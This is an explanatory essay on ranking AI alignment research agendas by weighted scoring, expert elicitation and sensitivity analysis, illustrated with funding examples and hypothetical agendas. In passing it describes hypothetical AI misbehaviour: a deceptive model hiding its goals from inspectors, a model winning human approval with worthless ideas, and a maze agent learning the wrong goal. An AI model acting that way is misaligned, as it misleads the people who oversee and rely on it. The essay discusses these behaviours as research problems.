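# Comparing AI alignment research agendas with structured expert judgment under deep uncertainty

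## What an alignment agenda is and what it is judged on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including future systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers have not agreed on a method. Some build tools for inspecting the inside of a trained model, some design training schemes in which models check one another's work, and some look for mathematical guarantees about what training will produce. Each such research programme is called an alignment agenda. Most agendas concern AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody has seen whether these agendas achieve their final purpose. Funders and researchers still have to choose among them. One way is to explain to experts what they are rating, ask them to rate the agendas on stated criteria, and combine the ratings by a fixed procedure.

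### One fund, three projects

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, runs a fund called the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. The fund had about £27 million to award in its first round. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and took 101 forward. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, which the UK government announced in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

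One winner, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Another, a group around the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the theory of incentives and information to AI and asks, among other things, what a deployed system should remember and forget. A third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, are trying to design an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) whose results follow a known probability distribution.

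A funder with money for only one of the three agendas would have no experiment available today to show which does most to keep a very capable system safe. The agendas also share no intermediate result on which to compare them.

Larger sums raise the same difficulty. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit then about a month old. The funder's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round, though $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The case for speed rests on the founders' belief that superintelligence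 may arrive within a few years and that current AI models can already do useful theoretical work on alignment. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million for a different reason, explaining in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that nobody yet knows which approaches will last, so outside work should be "uncorrelated" with what the large laboratories do. A funder could accept both arguments and still not know how to divide money among research agendas.

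### What alignment research is trying to do

UK AISI sets applicants two questions in *Our priority research areas*: how developers can prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if the systems attempt them, and how developers can design systems that do not attempt such actions.

Some researchers reserve the word "alignment" for the second question and call the first "control". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. It also warns that definitions in the field are not equivalent, and does not claim that its own are better. This is a problem for anyone who convenes a panel, because two experts may have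 different lists of alignment agendas in mind. The wide sense, which covers both questions, suits a funder better because both kinds of work compete for the same money.

### Four criteria for a complete proposal

The best-known criteria for judging approaches to alignment come from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which compares the proposals on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Hubinger regarded all four as necessary to any account of how to build safe advanced AI with machine learning.

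Outer alignment is whether developers train a system on an objective we would want it to pursue. The test is whether we would like the resulting model if it really were trying to optimise that objective. For example, if developers reward a model whenever a human approves of its answer, a model that excels at this will sometimes win approval with an idea that sounds compelling but proves worthless when somebody tries it.

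A system is inner aligned if it pursues the objective it was trained on. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes happens to have a green door. The agent may learn to seek green doors instead of exits and still score perfectly in training. Hubinger worried more about a deceptive model, one that has other goals and hides them. He thought tools for looking inside a model could plausibly catch faults like the green-door goal after training, but would be unlikely to catch a model actively trying to deceive its inspectors.

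Training competitiveness measures whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. A scheme that trains an agent by trial and error in an elaborate simulated world, or in the real one, may fail this test because collecting the data is slow and the agent learns little from each attempt. A rival who trains on text could overtake the team.

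Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. One of the eleven schemes, STEM AI, trains a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics so that it never learns to model humans, which makes it less able to trick them. Such a model might be superb at protein folding, but it would be no use as a manager, and Hubinger points out that it could not help with alignment research either.

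Hubinger includes the last two criteria because "do nothing" would otherwise rank first. Doing nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the world as exposed as before to whatever other developers build.

Critics dispute whether inner and outer alignment can be separated at all, and the outer criterion is easy to misread even on Hubinger's own terms. In Microscope AI, people study a predictive model to learn what it has learned and never let it act. Hubinger judged that this scheme probably fails outer alignment in the limit of perfect prediction. It might still be safe in practice, because inspection could stop the dangerous behaviour from developing. Outer alignment ratings therefore describe an idealised model, which may differ a good deal from the one developers would build, and experts who rate the latter are answering a different question.

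### Proposals and agendas

Each of Hubinger's eleven entries is a complete proposal, covering what to train, what objective to train it on, and how to check the result. Research groups almost always apply for funding to carry out only part of such a proposal.

Research on transparency tools, which are used to see what a model has learned, shows the difference. At least five of the eleven proposals rely on such tools, but the tools themselves have no training objective whose outer alignment an expert could rate, and they fill no economic niche. The same is true of the Stanford optimiser. If a panel still scores transparency research on all four criteria, each member has to imagine a complete proposal that includes it, and the members will probably imagine different ones.

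*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) groups agendas by the problem each could help with, which suits them better. It places 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Grouped this way, most agendas are candidate parts of larger proposals, so it makes sense to judge them by how much they would improve the proposals that need them. That improvement depends on whether anyone supplies the other parts. For example, a perfect training objective is of little use if nobody can tell whether the trained model has adopted it.

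The four criteria can still help a panel judge agendas. The panel can choose one or two complete proposals in advance and ask how much the agenda's success would improve each proposal on each criterion. This question is harder than "rate this from one to five", but it ensures that all panelists answer the same question.

### What an extra grant buys

Funders usually take a different approach, using three criteria developed in philanthropy to compare causes as different as malaria and prison reform. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* defines them as importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (whether it already receives adequate attention and resources), and tractability (whether more money could contribute to significant progress).

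In this loose form the criteria run together. An agenda with little funding can look neglected, and also important because its problem is still open, and also tractable because nobody has yet picked the easy results. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a careers advice organisation, removes the double counting by defining the three as factors of a single quantity:

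good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale; tractability, or solvability; and neglectedness. An agenda that looks less tractable can still be the better use of extra money if it is more neglected. Suppose two agendas address equally important problems. The first receives $10 million a year, and doubling that would solve 2 per cent of its problem. The second receives $100 million a year, and doubling that would solve 10 per cent of its problem, so it looks far more tractable. An extra $1 million would raise the first agenda's budget by 10 per cent and solve roughly 0.2 per cent of its problem. The same amount would raise the second's budget by 1 per cent and solve roughly 0.1 per cent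 of its problem.

The rating depends heavily on the estimate of tractability, or solvability, which 80,000 Hours considers typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires a forecast, while the other two mostly require measurement. For alignment, importance is also hard to measure. Coefficient Giving now puts somewhat less weight on tractability than in its early years, having found that a problem that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. Narrowly defined problems also tend to score better than the broad ones that contain them, so an advocate can improve an agenda's rating by defining it more narrowly.

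None of the three factors includes timing, which matters a great deal for alignment. If very capable systems arrive in three years, a ten-year programme finishes too late to influence them, however good its results. Some funders build time into the definition of tractability. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists how far they agreed that about $10 million of additional investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advancements in an area. It measured importance by agreement that solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year window disadvantages slower research. A low tractability rating in such a survey can mean that the work is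 hopeless, that it takes four years, or that it costs $50 million. A funder would respond differently to each, which is a good reason to ask about time to results separately.

### Three judgments inside one rating

When an expert gives an agenda four out of five, that one number usually combines her judgments of how likely the agenda is to work, how much it would be worth if it did, and how much difference funding would make.

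Agendas can rank differently on their chance of success, how much a grant would raise that chance, and how much success would be worth. Suppose a grant would raise one agenda's chance of success from 30 to 31 per cent and another's from 2 to 5 per cent. The first is much more likely to succeed, but if success is worth the same in both cases, the grant does three times as much good when spent on the second. If success of the first is worth ten times as much, the grant does more good there. An expert asked only how promising each agenda is could defend either ranking.

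Different people also have authority over the three judgments. Alignment researchers know most about whether a method will work. What counts as a good outcome is largely a matter of values, on which a researcher's view carries no special weight. 80,000 Hours invites readers who disagree with its values to substitute their own definition of scale, and notes that trade-offs between kinds of benefit are very sensitive to worldview. The effect of an extra dollar depends on what other funders will do, which a grant-maker may know better than any scientist. For instance, OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, without changing how UK AISI selected them. The value of that contribution therefore depends on the projects that would otherwise have just missed out, which may be weaker, or simply less lucky, than the average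 winner.

### Deep uncertainty

All three judgments would be easier if experts could put well-founded probabilities on the outcomes. When they cannot, the literature on long-term policy calls the situation deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the models that relate the main forces shaping the future, the probability distributions for the key variables in those models, and the value of the alternative outcomes. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, limit the term to uncertainties that cannot be treated probabilistically, including doubt about a model's structure and cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities.

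Alignment meets the definition on all three counts, though not everywhere. Researchers dispute the models because there is no settled theory of what goals training produces. Hubinger conceded in 2020 that "we don't understand our models' inductive biases very well", meaning the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. OpenAI allows that future breakthroughs may change the problem itself. The probabilities are also disputed, because there is no series of past superhuman systems from which to calculate a failure rate. This affects funders directly, since the 80,000 Hours method scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain reduction of a tenth. If one funder puts the chance at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, their scores will differ a hundredfold, and no existing data will show who is right. People also value the outcomes differently,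 especially where future generations are concerned or where a safer system would be less useful.

Other questions about the same agendas can be answered with ordinary methods. For example, the Stanford team plans an experiment that can show whether a particular change to a model's architecture speeds up training. But it is deeply uncertain whether more predictable training would make a superhuman system safer. *Defining uncertainty*, an earlier attempt to organize the vocabulary, distinguishes the location of an uncertainty from its level. This distinction is useful here because a panel can give sound probabilities for a project's near-term milestones and still have very little basis for estimating its ultimate effect.

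A funder can always write down a probability, and every grant implies one, but that gives the other parties no reason to agree with it. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (2016) explains that without such agreement, the analyst faces many plausible models, sets of inputs and sets of weights for the outcomes. Any single ranking of agendas comes from one combination of model, inputs and weights.

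Two kinds of methods address parts of the problem. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods that score options on several criteria and combine the scores, usually with weights for each criterion's importance. People using it must state their values openly, and can see whether changing those values changes the ranking. Structured expert judgment is a fixed, documented procedure for eliciting and combining experts' estimates, including their uncertainty. It deals with what is likely, and in some versions the analyst first tests the experts on questions with known answers. Neither method estimates the effect of extra funding unless someone asks for it, for example by having each expert estimate an agenda's chances with and without the grant.

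## What scores and weights must mean before they can be added

The most common form of MCDA gives each option a score on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results:

V(a) = w₁ × v₁(a) + w₂ × v₂(a) + … + wₙ × vₙ(a)

Here V(a) is the overall value of option a, vᵢ(a) is its score on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. Analysts call this the additive model. Morton (2017) points out in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that the model needs only elementary arithmetic, but using it well takes much conceptual care.

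Suppose a panel has agreed which complete proposal each of three hypothetical agendas would serve, and rates them out of 10.

| Agenda | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 2 |

With equal weights, A gets (8 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 6.33, B gets (4 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 6.00 and C gets (7 + 8 + 2) / 3 = 5.67. The order is A, B, C.

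Another funder worries mostly about models with hidden goals, and gives weights of 0.3 to outer alignment, 0.5 to inner alignment and 0.2 to competitiveness. Now A gets 2.4 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 5.5, B gets 1.2 + 3.5 + 1.4 = 6.1 and C gets 2.1 + 4.0 + 0.4 = 6.5. This reverses the previous order, so C now ranks first, B second and A third.

The two funders can reasonably rank the agendas differently because they want different things. A change in the ranking is more worrying when nobody's values or beliefs have changed, which can easily happen if the panel has not settled what its numbers mean.

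### What a score has to measure

Adding scores makes sense only if equal steps on a criterion are equally valuable. For example, going from 3 to 5 on inner alignment has to be worth as much as going from 6 to 8. This is called an interval scale. Celsius is an interval scale because the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary.

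Suppose the panel's ratings for inner alignment record only an order, with C best, then B, then A. The experts could then just as well have written 2, 7 and 10 for A, B and C instead of 3, 7 and 8. With equal weights, C would total 19 points, and A and B 18 each. C would move from last place to first, although no expert had changed her ranking of the agendas on any criterion.

To get more than a ranking, an analyst has to ask how strongly people prefer one option to another. Morton's example is a thirsty person who slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefers either to no iced drink, so tea and coffee should have close scores and no drink a much lower one. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, recommends measuring this by finding midpoints. Suppose a training method that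 doubles the cost of training scores 0 on training competitiveness, and one that adds no cost scores 100. The analyst asks the panel which extra cost lies halfway between the two in value. If the panel answers 20 per cent, a method that adds 20 per cent scores 50, rather than the 80 it would score on a straight line. The analyst then finds the midpoint of each half in the same way and draws a curve through the points.

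A panel that writes down a number for each agenda skips all this. The Government Analysis Function accepts such direct rating for light work, but warns that the method mixes up how well an option performs with how much the rater values that performance.

Scores of this kind are also harder to check than probabilities. If an expert is well calibrated, half of the events she calls 50 per cent likely will happen. Morton notes that strength of preference has no such test, because an observer can see which drink somebody picks but not how much she prefers it.

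### Gains that depend on each other

In the additive model, four extra points of outer alignment add the same amount to an agenda's total whatever its other scores are. This is valid only if the criteria are preferentially independent. The British Department for Communities and Local Government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) suggests testing this by asking whether you can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others. If an expert keeps answering that it depends on the other scores, the criteria are probably not independent.

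Morton gives the example of a house buyer. If the house is cheap, she can spend the money she saves on parties, and an extra room is worth a lot to her. If it is expensive, she can't afford parties, and the extra room is just more to clean. No fixed number of points for the room would be right in both cases.

Outer and inner alignment look like a clear case of this, because a better training objective does little good if the trained model ends up pursuing something else. Under the additive model, raising outer alignment from 4 to 8 adds the same amount to a proposal's total whether its inner alignment score is 0 or 10. This error matters less if every agenda under comparison scores reasonably well on both, but it matters a lot for an agenda like A, which has a high total despite an inner alignment score of 3.

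The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests two simple fixes. The panel can merge the dependent criteria into one, such as "how likely is the finished system to pursue what we intend?", or it can set a minimum score for each criterion and reject any agenda that scores below it before adding. If neither works, the panel needs a rule for combining scores that isn't purely additive.

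Criteria can be preferentially independent even when they are related in the world. Cars with better interiors usually cost more, yet most buyers can rate interiors without looking at the price. The British government's supplementary guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, tells analysts to avoid causally linked criteria. This is a sensible precaution against double counting, but the additive model does not require it.

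Double counting alone can change a ranking. Suppose someone adds a fourth criterion, "resistance to deception", and the experts take it to mean inner alignment, so they repeat their inner alignment scores. With equal weights, A falls from first place to last, averaging 22 / 4 = 5.5 while B and C both average 25 / 4 = 6.25.

A panel can test whether two criteria are distinct by imagining two options that differ on only one of them. If two agendas were equally good on everything, including the usefulness of the finished system, except that one was cheaper to train, most funders would prefer the cheaper one. Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are therefore separate reasons to prefer an agenda. But a panel that lists them separately and weights all its criteria equally gives competitiveness as a whole twice the weight of each other criterion, perhaps without meaning to.

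### A weight is an exchange rate

People often set weights by asking how important each criterion is. The British supplementary guidance says weights must not come from importance alone, and gives the example of a family buying a car. The family may care most about safety, but if all the cars on its shortlist are about equally safe, safety should have very little weight in choosing among them.

A weight sets how much a point on one criterion is worth in points on another. The Department for Communities and Local Government compares this to converting temperatures. A Celsius degree covers nine-fifths as much change as a Fahrenheit degree, so adding or comparing the two requires a conversion. If a criterion's scale changes and its weight does not, the same difference in performance counts for more or less than before.

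This is easy to do by accident. Many analysts rescale each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100. On outer alignment the three agendas run from 4 to 8, so C's score of 7 becomes (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) × 100 = 75. Rescaling every score this way, and keeping the weights equal, gives the averages in the table below. The table also shows the results when a fourth agenda, D, is added with scores of 0, 3 and 2. D is no better than any other agenda on any criterion. Adding it changes only the outer alignment scale, which now runs from 0 to 8.

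| Agenda | Outer | Outer, with D | Inner | Competitiveness | Average | Average, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 80 | 83.3 | 54.4 | 71.1 |
| C | 75 | 87.5 | 100 | 0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| D | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Stretching the scales changes the order from A, B, C to A, C, B. Adding D then puts B first, followed by A and C. The weights stay equal throughout, and no expert revises a rating.

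The stretching changed the exchange rate between criteria. On the original ratings with equal weights, one point of outer alignment was worth one point of competitiveness. After the stretching, the 100-point scale covered four of the original points on outer alignment but six on competitiveness, so an original point of outer alignment was worth one and a half points of competitiveness. This helped C overtake B, because C is three points ahead of B on outer alignment. When D stretched the outer alignment scale to eight original points, each of those points was worth only three-quarters of a point of competitiveness. B gained most from this because it is weakest on outer alignment.

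*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) identifies this as a general property of weighted averages. If the weights stay fixed, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales, so the weights need to change along with the scales. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) gives the correction for linear scales, which is to multiply each old weight by the new range divided by the old one. The original scales all ran from 0 to 10. Before D applied, the new ranges were 4, 5 and 6, so the equal weights should have become 4/15, 5/15 and 6/15. With these weights, A gets 66.7, B 60.0 and C 53.3, which restores the original order.

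Monat also shows how badly a ranking can go wrong without the correction. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling the prices stretches this $200 difference across the full range from 0 to 10, so the cheapest car wins, although the most expensive one has better fuel economy, performance and style.

### Swing weighting

The usual way to prevent this is swing weighting, in which the analyst asks about the ranges directly. The analyst first states the worst and best levels among the options being compared. For A, B and C these are 4 and 8 on outer alignment, 3 and 8 on inner alignment, and 2 and 8 on competitiveness.

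She then asks the panel to imagine an agenda with the worst score on every criterion (4, 3 and 2) and to choose one criterion to raise to its best level. Suppose they choose inner alignment. The swing from 3 to 8 gets 100 points, and the panel compares the other swings with it. If they think raising outer alignment from 4 to 8 is worth 60 per cent as much, that swing gets 60 points. If they think raising competitiveness from 2 to 8 is worth 40 per cent as much, it gets 40. Dividing each swing's points by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.3 for outer alignment, 0.5 for inner alignment and 0.2 for competitiveness.

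The Department for Communities and Local Government describes how a group can set a weight without letting the loudest member decide. Everyone writes down a figure before any discussion, and the group looks at the spread. Those with the highest and lowest figures explain their reasons, and the group discusses them. The decision-maker, or a few people with a broad view of the decision, then chooses the final weight.

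The panel can check the result by looking at the trade-offs it implies. Five points of inner alignment carry a weight of 0.5 and six points of competitiveness carry 0.2, so one point of inner alignment is worth three points of competitiveness. If the panel finds this absurd, it should revise its answers.

Applying the weights to the stretched scores gives 30 + 0 + 20 = 50 for A, 0 + 40 + 16.7 = 56.7 for B, and 22.5 + 50 + 0 = 72.5 for C, so C ranks first, then B, then A. The more worried of the two funders at the start used the same three weights, but on scales from 0 to 10. The same weights express different trade-offs on different scales, so readers learn very little from a weight reported without its scale.

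If D applies late, the panel can keep the old scales and let D's scores fall outside them. The stretched scale for outer alignment turns a score of 4 into 0 and a score of 8 into 100, so D's score of 0 becomes −100. D's total is −30, and the other three totals don't change. The Department for Communities and Local Government recommends keeping the old scales because the panel then doesn't have to set the weights again.

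Monat instead recommends wide scales, with ends drawn from the decision-maker's experience or imagination, together with ordinary importance weights, because he found in earlier experiments that people adjust their weights too little when ranges change. He suspects that using swing weights on such scales would correct for range twice. That would happen if the panel scored agendas on the wide scale but weighed only the narrower swings among the current applicants. If the scores and swings refer to the same two end points, the range enters only once. Wide scales suit a funder who receives applications over several years, since fewer newcomers will fall outside them. But "how important is inner alignment?" is still an unclear question on a wide scale, and someone still has to describe what a 0 and a 10 look like.

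### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

The best-known argument about new options changing a ranking concerns the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method that Thomas Saaty devised. Its users compare two things at a time and rate how much more important or better one is, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (overwhelmingly more). AHP turns these comparisons into weights for the criteria and scores for the options. In the original version, called the distributive mode, the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1, so each option gets a share of a fixed total.

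Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of an existing option could reverse the order of the original options. The three agendas can illustrate this if we assume that the pairwise comparisons reproduce the ratios of their ratings. With equal weights, A scores the average of 8/19, 3/18 and 8/17, which is 0.353, while B scores 0.337 and C scores 0.310. If somebody then submits an exact copy of A, the totals rise from 19 to 27 on outer alignment, from 18 to 21 on inner alignment and from 17 to 25 on competitiveness. A's score becomes the average of 8/27, 3/21 and 8/25, which is 0.253, narrowly behind B's new score of 0.254.

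The copy has raised the totals most on the two criteria where A is strong, so each point on those criteria is now a smaller share of the total. A rival could therefore displace A from first place by submitting an imitation of A.

*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) reviews the dispute that followed. In 1990, James Dyer treated many such reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that a change in the set of options may legitimately change the decision. They also proposed an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. Adding a copy of A then leaves the existing scores unchanged, because the best score on each criterion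 stays the same. An agenda that sets a new best score on some criterion still changes the exchange rates between criteria.

Saaty's reply has some merit, since a funder who has already paid for A has good reason to want a second A less. But the distributive mode responds to what people have submitted, not to what she has funded. If nobody has funded anything yet, an extra copy of A among the submissions is no evidence about whether A is better than B. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes a middle position, arguing that reversal does not in itself invalidate the method but that users must work out which situations it suits. The distributive mode seems a poor fit for comparing research agendas on their merits.

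Reversals also happen outside AHP. Kujawski (2003), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, describes the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where the judges' marks were used only to rank the skaters within each part of the contest. Michelle Kwan was ahead of Sarah Hughes until Irina Slutskaya, the last of the three contenders, skated. Slutskaya placed between them in the long programme, which moved Kwan from second to third in that part, and Hughes won the gold medal. When Kujawski ran a simplified version of the contest through AHP software, the distributive mode put Hughes first, while the ideal mode put Kwan first by a difference in the fourth decimal place.

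The Department for Communities and Local Government says the AHP reversal happens because the weights are not tied to the scales. AHP users say how important the criteria are before anyone has defined a unit for each one. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) likewise finds that analysts can avoid the reversals by linking how they normalise scores to how they set weights. If this is right, AHP has the same fault that put B first when D applied.

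AHP rankings can also depend on how the analyst turns words into numbers. Mazurek and Calvo took a comparison from a NASA manual in which astronauts judged which features of a planned lunar station were more important. NASA's analysts coded "more important" as 2 and a tie as 1. Mazurek and Calvo tried other codes for "more important" on six of the twenty features. With a code of 2 or 3, trash removal ranked just above a room table. With 4 or more, the table ranked higher, although the astronauts' judgments had not changed. They proved that this reversal cannot happen if the software combines the comparisons with a geometric mean instead of Saaty's method, and the geometric mean gives a tie for these two features. The original gap was tiny (0.163 against 0.162), which suggests that the astronauts' answers did not separate the two.

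### Multiplying ratings

Some funders and surveys multiply ratings instead of adding them. O'Brien and colleagues' survey, for example, multiplied importance by tractability. Ratings must meet stricter conditions to be multiplied than to be added.

Suppose experts rate two agendas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The first gets 5 and 1, and the second gets 2 and 2. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the first agenda and 4 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 would be equally reasonable, but the ratings would then be 4 and 0 for the first agenda and 1 and 1 for the second. The products would be 0 and 1, so the second would rank higher.

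The algebra shows why. If x and y are the ratings on the 1-to-5 scale, the product after recoding is

(x − 1)(y − 1) = xy − (x + y) + 1

Recoding therefore subtracts the sum of an agenda's ratings, and this sum differs between agendas. The lopsided agenda loses 6 and the even one loses 4. A weighted average doesn't have this problem, because subtracting 1 from every rating lowers every agenda's average by 1.

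Recoding can also change the ranking of agendas rated above the minimum. An agenda with average ratings of 4.6 and 2.4 has a product of 11.04, ahead of 10.89 for an agenda with 3.3 on both. After recoding, the products are 5.04 and 5.29, so the second agenda ranks higher.

Scores can be multiplied only if zero on their scale means none of the thing being measured, as it does for probabilities, dollars and years of life. Morton's example is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists calculate by multiplying the length of a life by a number for its quality. They multiply rather than add because zero extra years are worth nothing at any level of health. Multiplying is also the right way to combine the chance that an agenda works with the good it would do if it worked. A funder who does this needs to ask for probabilities and amounts rather than ratings such as "somewhat agree".

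Dividing scores by cost runs into the same difficulty. With equal weights and the original ratings, A scored 6.33 and B scored 6.00. If A costs £1.2 million and B costs £1 million, A offers 5.3 points per million and B offers 6.0, so B looks like better value. Suppose the panel then decides that an agenda scoring 5 is worth no money, and subtracts 5 from each score. A now has 1.33 points and B has 1.00, which makes 1.1 points per million for A and 1.0 for B, so A looks like better value. The Government Analysis Function therefore tells analysts choosing projects within a budget to set zero at the level that deserves no investment, and a funder has to settle that level before ranking agendas by score per pound.

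### Fixing the scales first

Defenders of MCDA can fairly say that most of these examples show people breaking its rules. A disciplined analyst describes the ends of each scale before anyone sets a weight, asks about swings between those ends, and keeps the scales fixed when new options are added. Under these rules, adding D cannot move B into first place. British government guidance similarly rejects "simple scoring and weighting" for its "lack of transparency and objectivity", but allows proper MCDA for narrowing down a long list of options. It does not allow MCDA for the final choice, which needs an analysis of costs.

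These rules remove the accidental changes in ranking, but they do not make the weights correct. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) observes that the weights people give can depend heavily on the method used to obtain them. The analyst should therefore report how far the weights could change before the ranking did. In one example from the British supplementary guidance, raising one weight from 50 to 60 per cent and reducing two others swaps first and second place.

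With the swing weights, C ranks first of the three agendas with 72.5 points. If the panel lowers the weight on inner alignment from 0.5 and keeps the 3-to-2 ratio between outer alignment and competitiveness, C stays first until the weight on inner alignment falls to about 0.35, below which A ranks first. To rank C first, the panel therefore only needs to agree that the weight on inner alignment is comfortably above 0.35.

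The panel may not need to agree on numerical weights. Suppose its members accept only that the swing on inner alignment matters at least as much as the one on outer alignment, which matters at least as much as the one on competitiveness. Because the model is additive, the analyst can compare two agendas under every set of weights consistent with this ranking by checking only three extreme sets.

| Weights (outer, inner, competitiveness) | A | B | C |
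|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50 | 40 | 87.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 66.7 | 54.4 | 58.3 |

C beats B in all three cases, so it beats B under every set of weights the panel could accept. If the funder can pay for only one agenda, the panel can rule out B and spend its time deciding between A and C.

The Department for Communities and Local Government reports that MCDA results often change surprisingly little when the weights and scores change, partly because options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others. Results for alignment agendas may be more sensitive if the safer methods are also more expensive, as with C.

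The scores need a sensitivity test, as the weights do. With the swing weights at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, C still ranks first if its inner alignment rating drops from 8 to 7. If the rating drops to 6, C's total falls to 52.5, and B ranks first with 56.7. A panel with limited time would do better to examine the evidence for the 8 than to argue over whether the weight on inner alignment should be 0.5 or 0.45.

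## Whether strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another

C ranked first with the swing weights although it scored only 2 out of 10 for competitiveness, and A ranked first with equal weights although it scored only 3 for inner alignment. The additive model allows this because it is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. Other rules limit or forbid compensation, and some of them rank a different agenda first.

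### Complete proposals and parts

If all four criteria are necessary, as Hubinger thought, a complete proposal that fails on inner alignment cannot make up for it by being inexpensive and useful. Being competitive in these ways may even make the failure worse, because more developers will adopt a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

This still allows some trade-offs. Hubinger accepts some delay in training, as long as a team keeps part of its lead. A funder can require a proposal to reach a minimum level on every criterion and, above that level, accept slower training in return for a safer model.

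The argument that an agenda must do well on every criterion is much weaker when the agenda supplies only one part of a proposal. Better tools for detecting deception may do nothing for competitiveness, so a panel that demands good scores on every criterion would reject them, even if another group already had a cheap training method that lacked only a reliable check. The tools could be worth funding even if they made training somewhat more expensive.

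### Products and minimums

Multiplying the three scores gives 192 for A (8 × 3 × 8), 196 for B (4 × 7 × 7) and 112 for C (7 × 8 × 2), so B ranks first. A high score can still offset a low one, since doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a zero on any criterion makes the whole product zero.

If we multiply scores across criteria, we have to apply the weights as exponents, because multiplying every score on one criterion by the same number doesn't change the ranking. With exponents of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, B ranks first with 5.9, followed by C with 5.8 and A with 4.9. A weighted sum with the same weights ranks C first.

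When ratings are multiplied, the order also depends on where the scale starts. If grades ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, A would score 324 and B 320, which would put A first.

A stricter rule ranks agendas by their lowest scores. This gives A 3, B 4 and C 2, so B ranks first again. The rule allows no compensation, so an agenda with 4 on all three criteria would tie with B, although B is much better on two of them. The rule also treats a 3 for inner alignment and a 3 for competitiveness as equally bad.

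Neither rule works if the worst applicant on each criterion scores zero and the best sets the top of the scale. Each of the three agendas is the worst on one criterion, so all three would tie at zero under both rules. A zero must instead mean that the proposal would certainly fail, regardless of who else applies.

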